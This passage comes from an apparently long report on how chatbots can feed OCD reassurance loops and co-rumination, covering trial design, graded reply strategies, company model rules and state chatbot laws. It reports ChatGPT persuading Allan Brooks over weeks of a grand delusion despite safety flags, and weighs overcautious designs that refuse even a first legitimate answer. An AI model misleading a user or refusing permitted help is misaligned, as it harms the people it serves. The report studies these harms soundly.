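Still, the evidence that chatbots bring relief is stronger than the evidence that they cause harm over weeks. Randomised trials have shown relief, at least from anger and from distress after a breakup. The case for harm rests mainly on theory, individual accounts and associations that reverse causation could explain. One of the few studies to follow people over time found no sign that dependence on AI made adolescents more distressed.

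### A trial that could decide the matter

To find out whether a chatbot's replies keep a worry going, researchers would have to assign the style of reply at random and follow the worry for several weeks. They should recruit people who already take the same fears to a chatbot again and again, including some with OCD, because the question hardly arises for anyone else. A suitable trial could have three groups:

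- One group uses a chatbot that gives a full and confident answer every time.
- Another uses the same model with the same design. It answers a new question just as fully, but gives a loop-interrupting reply when the person returns to a doubt it has already addressed.
- The remaining participants get no chatbot from the researchers and agree not to take such worries to one, but they fill in all the same questionnaires.

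Such comparisons are feasible. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Some participants in the proposed trial would receive a lot of reassurance, but no more than they already get from the chatbots they use. Every version of the chatbot would have to respond to a suicidal crisis in the same way.

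Participants would rate their fear from 0 to 100 before asking, straight after the reply, ten minutes later, an hour later and the next morning. Their phones would also prompt them for ratings at random times. Otherwise, anyone who stopped asking would also stop giving ratings, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that person was calm or still afraid.

The researchers would then count how often each person returned to the same worry. A message would count as a return if it concerned the same feared outcome and contained no new fact that called for a new answer. The driver's question about dents in the dark would count, even though he hadn't mentioned dents before, but a question about a letter from the police would not. Two people who didn't know which group a participant was in should count the returns across all of that participant's chats. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend that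 researchers track both immediate checking and the later recurrence of a concern, and that they distinguish reassurance seeking from monitoring that is part of a care plan.

If the researchers counted only messages to the chatbot, a chatbot that people used less because it annoyed them would look effective. Participants would therefore also report each evening how often they had asked relatives, searched online, used another chatbot or checked something themselves. The researchers would separately analyse worries like the woman's, which are closer to co-rumination. For these, they would record how long people spent analysing the problem and whether they took any step outside the conversation, such as ringing the friend.

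The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. A standard approximation for comparing the averages of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where n is the number of people needed in each group and δ is the difference in standard deviations. The constants limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.3, n is about 174. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers would have to recruit about 218 per group, or roughly 650 in all. They might need more, because a few people would probably account for most of the returns. By the same formula, groups the size of those in the Moodie study would reliably reveal only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations.

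The table below shows how to interpret some possible results for the group that got loop-interrupting replies, compared with the group that always got full answers.

| Fear straight after a reply | Returns to the worry, from any source | Fear weeks later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Fewer | Lower | Repeated answers had been prolonging the worry |
| Higher | As many | As high | The interrupting replies took away comfort and achieved nothing |
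| Higher | Fewer | Higher | People gave up asking but stayed afraid |
| As high | As many | As high | The style of reply makes little difference |

The first result would not show whether a chatbot that always answers is worse than no chatbot. To find out, the researchers would compare the full-answer group with the people who had no chatbot.

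## Recognising a loop and replying in a way that breaks it

A chatbot has to recognise a loop before it can interrupt it. The purpose a question serves for the person asking is a better guide than its subject, since one person may ask about a lump or a curt text message once and another forty times. Zaboski and colleagues use the term "reassurance episode" when an urge to resolve uncertainty drives the question, whatever its subject.

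Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could respond differently to questions that match the most common kinds of OCD, such as fears of contamination or of harming someone. This might alert a chatbot a little sooner, but most people who ask whether they could be pregnant have an ordinary reason. It would also miss the woman whose friend left her out of a dinner, because her worry doesn't resemble a typical obsession.

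### Signs of a loop

The clearest sign of a loop is that the user repeats a doubt in new words without adding any new facts, as when the driver asks about the radio and then about dents. A parent who writes five times in one night about a baby's fever may look similar, but if the baby's temperature is rising, each message could call for different advice.

People in a loop also tend to reject the answers they get. They write "but what if", or ask whether the chatbot is only being kind. Of the 20 patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed, 13 described an ideal way to reassure them. Patients wanted the other person to look confident and show careful thought about the question. So a user who tells a chatbot to be more definite, or to think harder, may want to hear the same answer delivered more convincingly.

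Urgency is another sign of a loop, and users can often detect it better than a chatbot can. In *ChatOCD*, a therapist at the American mental health provider Sheppard Pratt suggests that people with OCD pause before typing and ask themselves whether this feels urgent, whether they are trying to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether they are more distressed than curious. The therapist learned this after spending several nights frantically asking a chatbot how to make a baby sleep longer.

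Some people stop asking only when an answer feels right. In the interview that Zaboski and colleagues are developing, clinicians ask patients what happens if an answer "doesn't quite land" and how they know when to stop. A chatbot would have to ask too, because users stop writing both when they have finished a task and when an answer finally feels right.

Co-rumination is harder to spot because the woman brings new material every evening. But she keeps returning to the same dinner, asking why her friend did it and what it means, and after three evenings she still hasn't decided whether to ring her friend. A bereaved person may have good reasons to return to the same event for weeks, so a chatbot should be slower to treat their repetition as a loop.

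### Four tests for telling help from reassurance

A person with OCD can use a chatbot to get better as well as to seek reassurance. Suppose the driver has started exposure and response prevention (ERP) and asks a chatbot to help him plan his practice drives. Zaboski and colleagues propose looking at four features of such a conversation.

- **The stopping rule.** Useful help ends when the task is done. The driver asks for ten roads with potholes, gets them and closes the chat. If he keeps revising the list until it feels "just right", he is waiting for a feeling.
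- **What happens to the uncertainty.** Useful help leaves the doubt in place. The chatbot can help him write down what he expects to happen on the drive. If he asks how likely he is to hit someone on that road, the answer takes away the uncertainty that the drive was supposed to provoke.
- **Transfer.** He should need less help as the weeks pass. If he can't plan a drive without the chatbot after two months of treatment, it has replaced the skill.
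- **The treatment plan.** Rehearsing what he and his therapist agreed carries out the plan. Asking the chatbot whether the drive is a good idea replaces the plan with a second opinion.

Zaboski and colleagues give the stopping rule the most weight. They see grounds for concern if a patient stops only when something feels right, regardless of the other features. They don't offer the four features as a checklist, because the features overlap and nobody yet knows whether they separate real cases reliably.

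Many users have no therapist, so the fourth test can't help with them. The first works for anyone. A chatbot could ask what the user would like to have by the end of the conversation. The user might name a task, such as "a message I can send to my friend", or a state that may never come however many replies the chatbot gives, such as "to be sure she doesn't hate me".

### What a single chat can reveal

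Some of these signs appear within one conversation. Others require a record of earlier conversations, or information that only the user has.

| Sign | Within one chat | With memory of earlier chats |
|---|---|---|
| The same doubt in new words | Visible from the second message | Visible even if the user opens a new chat each time |
| Rejected answers | Visible if the user objects in writing | Visible if the user brings an old answer back |
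| Urgency | Partly visible in the wording | Clearer from the timing and number of chats |
| Stopping when an answer feels right | Only if the user says so | A return the next morning is a hint |
| Transfer of a skill | Not visible | Visible over weeks |
| Relation to a treatment plan | Only if the user describes the plan | Visible if the user has stored the plan |

Even a chatbot that stores every past conversation has no record that the driver also asked his sister and two other chatbots, unless he tells it. If he begins by writing that three people have told him it was a pothole, the chatbot may be able to recognise the loop from that message alone.

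Many products also let a user request a new reply to the same message. The company can count these requests, but the model's input usually doesn't include the rejected replies. A user can therefore reject ten answers in a row with no record of it in the input, unless the company adds the count.

### A graded sequence of replies

In September 2026, Zaboski and colleagues wrote that no one had yet evaluated whether their proposed strategies for AI reassurance are practical, acceptable to patients or effective. The case for any particular way of replying therefore rests on research with partners, parents and therapists. That research supports having the chatbot give less of an answer each time the doubt returns, without becoming less supportive.

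1. The chatbot answers the first question accurately, with as much confidence as the evidence allows, and doesn't offer to analyse the matter further.
2. When the doubt returns, it acknowledges the fear and refers back to the earlier answer without adding new arguments.
3. If the user asks again, it points out, tentatively, that this looks like the same doubt and that the answers haven't lasted.
4. It invites the user to leave the doubt open for a set time.
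5. If the user turns to why this happened or what it means about him, it moves the conversation towards a concrete next step.
6. It stops discussing this doubt but goes on helping with everything else.

These steps can take fewer than six messages. If a user says at the outset that a doctor has already answered the question, the chatbot could start at the second or third step. If the user later mentions a new fact that matters, the chatbot returns to the first step, because the user now has a new question.

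A risk to someone's life overrides the sequence. One person whose posts Barkhuff analysed had turned to AI during an OCD spiral, thinking "I need some reassurance or I might hurt myself". It would be dangerous for a chatbot to treat this only as reassurance seeking. Zaboski and colleagues want clinicians to distinguish unwanted thoughts of harm, which are a common obsession, from suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that can't tell which the person is having should ask directly and make sure they can reach human help.

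### The driver's evening with two chatbots

In the invented example below, the driver writes the same six messages to an ordinary chatbot and to one that follows the sequence. In a real conversation, his later messages would depend on the replies.

| The driver's message | Ordinary reply | Loop-interrupting reply |
|---|---|---|
| I felt a bump under one wheel on the way home. Could I have hit someone? | Almost certainly not. It was probably a pothole. You would have heard an impact and found damage. Shall we go through the drive together? | A pothole is far more likely, and nothing you describe points to a person. If you had seen or heard someone, you should ring the police. |
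| The radio was on. Would I still have heard it? | Yes. An impact like that is loud, and you would also have felt it in the steering wheel. | That's a horrible thought to be stuck with. The radio doesn't change what I said earlier. |
| I've looked at the bumper and there's nothing. Does a dent always show in the dark? | Usually, especially if you use a torch. You could look again in daylight to be sure. | I may be wrong, but this looks like the same doubt again. My last two answers seem to have helped for only a few minutes, so I don't think another would last. |
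| Please just tell me once more and then I'll go to bed. | You did not hit anyone. You can sleep soundly. | I can see how much you want this to be over. Could you leave it open until breakfast, and see whether the fear stays as strong as it is now? It will be uncomfortable, but I think you can manage it. |
| Why am I like this? Normal people don't do this. | There could be many reasons, such as perfectionism or your upbringing. Were you an anxious child? | Plenty of people get caught in doubts like this, and there is good treatment if it happens often. What would you be doing now if you hadn't felt the bump? |
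| Writing to my landlord about the boiler. | Good idea. And if the drive starts to worry you again, I'm here at any hour. | Let's do that. When did it stop working? |

The ordinary replies are all kind, and most are reasonable. But the second gives the driver a new sensation to search his memory for, the third gives him something to check in the morning, and the last prompts him to return to the subject just as he is leaving it. The fourth also claims more than any chatbot can know.

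The replies in the right-hand column still contain some reassurance. When the chatbot says "The radio doesn't change what I said earlier", it is telling him again that he is probably innocent, and if it repeated this all night, he could use it for reassurance like any other answer. The reply is a compromise for someone who has come back only once and may simply have forgotten to mention the radio.

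Suppose the driver had written in his last message that a neighbour saw an ambulance on that road at about the same time. The ambulance may have nothing to do with him, but this is new information and he can't assess it just by thinking. The chatbot should then tell him to ring the police and give them the facts, even though it has just asked him to leave the doubt unresolved.

### Why the first answer should be a real one

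OCD Action, a British charity, distinguishes assurance, or making sure of something, from reassurance, which is making sure again. Assurance makes sense whenever there is doubt, but reassurance can become a compulsion. The driver's first question asks for assurance, so a chatbot that refused to answer it would be treating an ordinary request as a symptom.

Therapists also answer a client's question the first time. The Sheppard Pratt therapist would tell a new client with disturbing thoughts about harm or sex that such thoughts are common and don't need to be taken seriously. When the client asks again later, the therapist might jokingly agree that the client is a terrible person. The joke can work when two people know each other and have agreed on what they are doing. A chatbot shouldn't try it with a frightened stranger, who could take it literally, but it can also explain once and then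 respond differently.

### Support when the answer stops

A chatbot that stops giving reassurance needs another way to respond. Neal and Radomsky (2019), in *How Do I Say This?*, tested two ways of responding with 102 participants. While a partner watched, each participant did a kitchen task designed to make them feel that something could be unsafe, then sought reassurance before making a decision about safety. Half of the partners withheld reassurance, as therapists usually advise relatives to do. The other half offered support to help the participant cope.

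Participants rated the supportive response as much more helpful (d = 1.22, where d is the difference between averages in standard deviations). If the ratings followed a bell curve, nearly nine in ten people who got support rated it above the other group's average. People who got support also tended to seek less reassurance (d = 0.33), but this difference was not statistically significant. With 51 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

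This is good evidence that people prefer support to a bare refusal, and weaker evidence that support makes them ask less. There was no sign that a kind response encourages more asking, which a designer might fear. Neither group received ordinary reassurance, so we can't tell how either response compares with simply answering. The experiment also covered only one task, whereas the driver might face the same response every night for a month.

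In *What do you really need?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019), 179 people, both participants and partners familiar to them, read descriptions of the two approaches. Both groups rated support as more acceptable and chose it more often when they had to pick one. But they were judging descriptions, and someone in the middle of a spiral might prefer getting the answer they want over either approach.

A small study should add evidence from patients. According to the Health Research Authority's *A comparison of treatments for reassurance-seeking*, researchers at University College London plan to recruit 12 patients with OCD and one relative or friend of each. Over four weeks of therapy, the patients will alternate between response prevention alone and response prevention with emotional support, and rate the effects daily. An ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion in October 2025.

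### Why refusal alone is a poor design

Barkhuff proposes that chatbots should not answer questions a person asks repeatedly and should pause conversations that have lasted for hours. The first proposal deals directly with repetition, but people who can't get reassurance from one source often look for another, so the chatbot needs to refuse in a way that makes the user less likely to open a different chatbot. The second is a timer-based measure, like break reminders, and would miss the driver, whose messages take thirty seconds each.

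In *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis give several reasons for doubting that withholding reassurance is enough. It addresses the reassurance but not the belief that makes the person ask for it. It can also imply that relatives are to blame for the illness. Some reassurance helps a family get through the day, for example by letting everyone leave the house on time. Above all, withholding reassurance doesn't give the person something else to do instead.

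Their alternative is to help people seek support in coping with their distress. They argue that support doesn't interfere with learning because it isn't meant to prevent a disaster. If the driver gets encouragement and sleeps badly, he can still discover that no police came. So far, the main clinical evidence for this treatment is their own study of one older adult with severe, long-standing OCD, who did well.

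Halldorsson and Salkovskis also surveyed 177 qualified therapists and 20 international experts. All groups thought treatment should help patients develop another response, such as seeking support, and none thought therapists should deliberately ignore requests for reassurance. The experts couldn't agree on whether to firmly instruct patients to stop asking. A chatbot that simply announced it would no longer discuss the matter would be doing something most of these therapists would avoid.

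The two psychologists go further for people who aren't in treatment, and consider it inappropriate for professionals to tell those people's carers, as a general rule, to withhold reassurance. Many chatbot users caught in a loop aren't in treatment and haven't agreed to any plan, so a chatbot has good reason to ask, at the third or fourth step, whether the user would like it to stop answering. If the driver says no, the chatbot can still decline to add new arguments, but it has less reason to insist on a long wait.

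### What parents learn to say

Treatment for anxious children offers the best evidence that changing one person's replies can help another. In Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a therapist works only with the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a plan for a Dutch study, describes 12 weekly one-hour sessions in which parents learn to give supportive responses. These responses acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope. A mother might say, "I know this is really frightening, and I know you can get through it."

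The parents then choose one accommodation to change, such as answering the same question at bedtime. They tell the child about the plan in a letter before it starts. They choose another accommodation only after they have kept to the plan.

A randomised trial by Eli Lebowitz and colleagues compared 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for anxious children with 12 sessions of SPACE for parents. Evaluators who didn't know which treatment a child had received found significant improvement in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Open Minds' *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder* reports that accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

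The children in the SPACE group never saw a therapist, so any effect of the treatment must have reached them through their parents. However, the trial had no untreated group, and some children would have improved without treatment. It also can't show which part of SPACE helped, because parents both reduced accommodation and learned to respond supportively. In *Tele-SPACE*, the parents of 50 children with anxiety disorders or OCD joined video groups. Afterwards, the mothers accommodated less and the children were less anxious, but this study had no comparison group.

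A chatbot can copy the wording of a supportive response more easily than it can copy a parent's position. A parent is there at breakfast, can keep to a plan for weeks, and knows whether the child has gone to ask Grandma. The child also can't replace the parent with a more obliging one. A chatbot could more easily imitate the letter, by telling a user while he is calm what it will do the next time the doubt comes back and asking whether he agrees. If it then refused to reassure him, it would be following a plan he had accepted, which should feel less like abandonment.

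### From "why" to a next step

The fifth step draws on research about rumination. Edward Watkins, a psychologist at the University of Exeter, thinks abstract, general thinking contributes to depression. "Why do people always drop me?" is an abstract question, whereas the woman can answer a concrete one such as "What did she write on Tuesday, and what could I do about it this week?"

In concreteness training, people repeatedly practise thinking about upsetting events in specific terms. Watkins and Moberly (2009), in *Concreteness training reduces dysphoria*, tried it with people who had depressive symptoms at two consecutive weekly assessments. All of them did relaxation training, and a randomly chosen group also did concreteness training. They practised daily for a week with recordings. Depressive symptoms fell significantly more in the group that did both. Rumination also fell more in that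 group, but this difference was only marginally significant.

The comparison with relaxation is a strength, because both groups had a daily exercise and some reason to expect improvement. But this was a one-week pilot study, and its participants did the exercises repeatedly. A chatbot that asks one concrete question gives the user much less practice.

Larger reviews support treatments that directly target repetitive negative thinking. Stenzel and colleagues corrected their meta-analysis in January 2026, after a critic questioned how they had sorted the treatments. They moved several treatments into the targeted group, including metacognitive therapy, which works on people's beliefs about their own thinking. The correction replaces the original effect sizes for both groups, but the conclusion that targeted treatments work better has not changed.

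These treatments may not need to be delivered in person. Stenzel and colleagues found no significant advantage for in-person treatment over other formats, such as internet programs. Watkins, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Guided self-help concreteness training as an intervention for major depression*, offered concreteness training as guided self-help in primary care. Cook, Mostazir and Watkins (2019), in *Reducing Stress and Preventing Depression (RESPOND)*, offered online rumination-focused CBT to students who worried or ruminated a great deal. A chatbot could deliver similar exercises, but a program has a beginning, an end and a fixed set of tasks, whereas a user can steer a chatbot conversation back to the friend at any time.

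Concrete questions can also feed the loop. If a chatbot asked the driver exactly where the bump was and what he felt under the wheel, it would help him replay the drive, which is one of his compulsions. For him, the concrete question has to be about the rest of his evening. The woman may benefit from going over what her friend actually wrote, as long as she does it once and then decides whether to ring.

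### Why it is hard to stop answering

Halldorsson and Salkovskis cite earlier research in which carers said that giving an answer helped them move on, lowered their own distress and reduced the risk of an aggressive reaction. Therapists also struggle to withhold reassurance. In the survey, the experts found this easier than other therapists did, and less experienced therapists reported more personal difficulty, such as guilt, than colleagues with over five years of practice. Halldorsson and Salkovskis also quote another paper's warning that inexperienced therapists may spend whole sessions telling patients with OCD how unlikely their fears are.

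Oxford research described in the university archive's entry for *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* gave carers a task in which they had to withhold reassurance. It linked their difficulty partly to a focus on immediate benefits. The researcher then developed a single online session to change how carers accommodate. Early results were promising, but the test mainly assessed whether the session was practical and acceptable to carers.

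A chatbot doesn't feel guilty or fear an argument, so withholding reassurance should be easier for it than for a tired mother. But its developers may have trained it on ratings that people give straight after a reply, which, like guilt and fear of an argument, favour replies with immediate benefits. An instruction to withhold reassurance then has to counteract that training in every conversation. Developers could instead train the chatbot on whole conversations in which OCD therapists have marked the point where another answer stops being useful.

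### What users can set up themselves

Users can act without waiting for companies, because many chatbots let them save instructions that apply to every conversation. When the Sheppard Pratt therapist asked ChatGPT for a suitable instruction, it suggested telling the chatbot about the OCD and adding, "Please do not give reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates." It also suggested asking the chatbot to gently steer reassurance-seeking questions towards ERP or tolerating uncertainty. Zaboski and colleagues mention that a chatbot could also send repeated questions back to the user's therapist.

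An instruction this broad also blocks the first answer. If the same person develops new chest pain, he needs to know whether it could be an emergency, and answering that requires a kind of probability estimate. A narrower instruction would ask the chatbot to answer a new question once, and not to answer it again unless he brings a new fact. This instruction would be harder to follow because the chatbot would have to recognise the repetition.

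Current models follow such instructions imperfectly, according to Zaboski and colleagues, and the Sheppard Pratt therapist warns that a chatbot may need reminding of them. A distressed user can also open a chat in which the instructions don't apply, or use a different product. Telling a company about a diagnosis is also a privacy risk, because the company may store it outside the protections that cover medical records.

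The instruction not to reassure him can itself become part of the driver's illness. He might ask about the bump just to see whether the chatbot refuses. If it reassures him, he has a reason to rewrite the instruction, and if it refuses, he may wonder whether it would still refuse if he worded the question differently. Zaboski and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for this kind of checking.

They put more faith in gradual practice. A patient first keeps a record of what set off each question, what he asked and how he felt afterwards. This may show him that he went to the chatbot for relief and came away with more questions. He and his therapist then agree on a series of limits, from easier to harder:

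- He asks one question only, with no follow-up for reassurance and no rewording to get a more certain answer.
- He makes small decisions before consulting the chatbot.
- He makes small decisions without consulting it at all.
- He does the same with more important decisions.

After each step, he looks at whether his fear came true and whether he could bear the distress. For the driver, the first limit would mean asking about the bump once and then leaving the radio and the dents alone. He should also count what he asks his sister and types into search engines, because he may start seeking reassurance there instead.

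The limits should apply only to the driver's requests for reassurance. Some patients rely on AI to start tasks, organise information or write in a second language. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a patient who finishes treatment unable to write an email has only exchanged one impairment for another. The driver can keep using the chatbot to write letters to his landlord, provided he doesn't repeatedly ask it whether they sound rude.

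Zaboski and colleagues put the graded practice first and treat saved instructions as an extra, because products change and free versions often have fewer settings than paid ones. A patient can practise waiting ten minutes before asking, whichever chatbot he uses.

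## Break reminders, company rules and laws

Companies can also interrupt a conversation without changing how the chatbot replies, by showing reminders to take a break, capping the length of a chat, or running separate software that looks for signs of trouble. Several American states now require some reminders. Most of these measures respond to long use, emotional attachment or suicidal thoughts, but the driver who keeps asking about the bump may show none of these.

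### Reminders and chat limits

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025, when OpenAI announced them in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The pop-up reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI said the reminders were meant to keep users in control of their time. It didn't say how long a session lasts before the pop-up appears, or give any figures on whether people stop when they see it.

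The driver will probably never see a break reminder. If he asks forty questions in a day and spends thirty seconds on each, he uses the chatbot for only twenty minutes, spread over forty visits. A timer that restarts with each visit would never go off. Even a timer that added up all his use would take nine days to reach three hours, the interval in several state laws. Someone who spends four hours on a spreadsheet with the same chatbot would get a reminder after three. A much shorter interval wouldn't solve this, because it would interrupt almost everyone else before it reached him, and people would probably learn to dismiss the reminders.

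A timer suits co-rumination better. The woman whose friend left her out of a dinner may spend two hours on the messages in one sitting, and a pop-up could at least make her notice the time.

Long use is also some indication of trouble. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the heaviest users in research by OpenAI and MIT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But nobody in the 28-day trial averaged even half an hour a day, so a reminder after an hour or more would have missed most of their use.

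Another reason to break up long chats, unrelated to worry, is that a chatbot's safeguards may be less reliable in them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company had to improve. Its later *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. But those conversations were about self-harm and suicide, so the figure doesn't show how ChatGPT handles repeated requests for reassurance about an everyday worry.

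*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post from late 2025, mentions that Anthropic capped the length of Claude conversations. When a chat reaches its cap, the user can open another, where a chatbot without memory has no record of its earlier answers.

A company could test its reminders by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how often people in each half return to the same subject over the next day. A reminder hasn't helped if it ends a two-hour conversation at 11 p.m. but leads the user to start six short ones on the same subject before midnight.

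### What the published rules ask of models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. They also want people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

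This nearly describes the driver. At lunch the next day he probably wouldn't endorse having asked forty times, and many of the posters Barkhuff studied already regretted asking so often. At eleven at night, though, he might insist that he needs one more answer. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and they see real downsides to excessive caution. The passage on wellbeing has no example of someone who keeps asking the same thing, so Claude has to judge which consideration matters more.

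Askell and colleagues deliberately leave such cases to judgement. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this doesn't help, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the user. A flat rule against answering any worry twice could have a similar effect, and would also deny a second answer to a parent who asks again because their baby's fever is rising. But Askell and colleagues concede that judgement is harder to check from outside, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document.

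OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, summarised it as avoiding patterns "that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant".

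So both companies encourage users to have other people in their lives. That is good advice for someone who has stopped seeing friends, but it does little for the driver, who has already asked his sister about the bump. If a chatbot suggests that he talk to someone he trusts, he may take this as permission to ask her again.

The format of the rules also makes a loop easy to miss. OpenAI illustrates the Model Spec with short examples of a prompt and a reply rather than whole conversations. This works well for the example in which a user asks for help starting a tobacco company, but the driver's third question would look harmless if it were shown the same way.

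One of OpenAI's rules could prolong co-rumination. If a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help her think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, not to give her an answer. This keeps ChatGPT from telling her how to live. But if she has weighed the same pros and cons every evening for a month, she doesn't need another round, and the rule as OpenAI announced it has no exception for this situation.

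In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. The driver's frequent thirty-second visits would look like a success by both measures.

### Warnings about dependence

When Anthropic gave Claude a memory of past conversations in 2025, it added instructions against letting users become emotionally attached or dependent. Claude was to watch for "dependency indicators", including remarks such as "talking to you helps". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* calls such remarks harmless and suggests that people with a real problem would probably word it differently.

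That criticism seems fair. The driver might well write that talking helps, since it does for ten minutes, but so would someone who has just had a good conversation about a bereavement. Claude could learn more from the remark if it also had a record of what the user asked afterwards. A more useful memory instruction barred Claude from ever applying stored preferences that discourage honest feedback, such as a liking for excessive praise. If Claude followed it, the woman couldn't use memory to make Claude take her side against her friend every time.

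OpenAI published an example of how ChatGPT should answer a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it. It then offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud" and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The statement about adding to what people give is sensible, but for someone who ruminates, the offer encourages them to come back and the question encourages them to analyse, as in many of the GPT-5.4 replies that Wang studied.

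### How OpenAI counts emotional reliance

OpenAI counts emotional reliance as concerning when someone shows signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It found such signs in 0.03% of messages, as well as in the 0.15% of weekly users already mentioned. Hailey, the woman in Armstrong's case report, probably wouldn't have met this definition, because she still had friends and a job.

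The company also reported how much an October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved its handling of these conversations. The results depend a good deal on who did the grading.

| Conversations | Graded by | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real use of ChatGPT | OpenAI's own estimate | About 80% fewer replies that broke its rules |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
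| Over 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated graders | 97% acceptable, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5 |

The automated graders are language models, according to OpenAI's account of the tests. Unacceptable replies fell from 50% to 3% in the automated grading, a drop of 94%, compared with a drop of 42% in the clinicians' grading. The two results needn't match, because they compare the update with different older models. The clinicians' figure is safer to rely on, though the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that a test on which the model scores 97% is now too easy to reveal much.

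All three results describe only what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether users became less dependent. A chatbot could do very well on all three and still answer the same question from the same user every ten minutes.

In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures performance on mental health at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. The update also included separate tests for users under 18 for the first time. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These would be much better than tests of single replies for studying repeated reassurance seeking, provided the simulated user keeps asking.

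Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Less sycophancy should help the woman more than the driver.

### Detection that doesn't lead to anything

Software that runs alongside the chatbot could look for loops across a whole day's messages, but it protects users only if the company runs it during the conversation and has decided what to do when it detects a problem. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of the exchange. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, yet the conversation continued.

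What should happen after the tool flags someone depends on how often it is wrong. OpenAI points out that when a problem is rare, even an accurate test can flag more people who don't have it than people who do. As an invented example, suppose that 150 in every 100,000 users are in the state the tool looks for, and that it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 143 people correctly and about 999 by mistake, so only one flag in eight would be right. With that many mistakes, a company might let the tool trigger a gentle question but not lock the account, because people flagged by mistake can ignore the question.

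Loops may be easier to detect than delusions, because repeated questions are visible in the text. ChatGPT already has part of what this would require, since OpenAI has introduced safety summaries to help the model recognise risks that become clear only over time. The summaries don't seem to make ordinary chats worse. In OpenAI's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, and the areas OpenAI mentions for possible expansion are biology and cyber security. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, also told Platformer that memory of earlier chats could improve ChatGPT's responses.

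A product that kept such a record could interrupt after a certain number of repeated questions instead of after a set time. When the driver asked about the bump for the fourth time since nine o'clock, it could show him his earlier question and the answer he got, then wait ten minutes before replying on that subject. The delay would restore some of what Zaboski and colleagues call therapeutic friction. The product would have to skip the delay if he added a new fact or seemed to be in danger. He could also still open another chatbot while he waited.

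### State laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes it as the first broad state law to protect minors who use companion chatbots. New York's earlier law has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires regular notices that the user is talking to an AI, and referral to crisis services when there is a risk of self-harm, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington followed in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

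Gluck compares three of these laws in detail.

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Products | Human-like chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Chatbots designed to simulate companionship, which remember the user, raise emotional topics unasked and keep up a personal dialogue | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship |
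| "This is an AI" notice for all users | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would take it for a human | At the start, then every three hours |
| Notices for minors | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | At the start, then every hour, with no break reminder |
| Limits on ways of keeping minors engaged | None | Variable rewards or affirmations, and guilt when the user wants to leave | A longer list, including excessive praise, prompts to return for support, and discouraging breaks |

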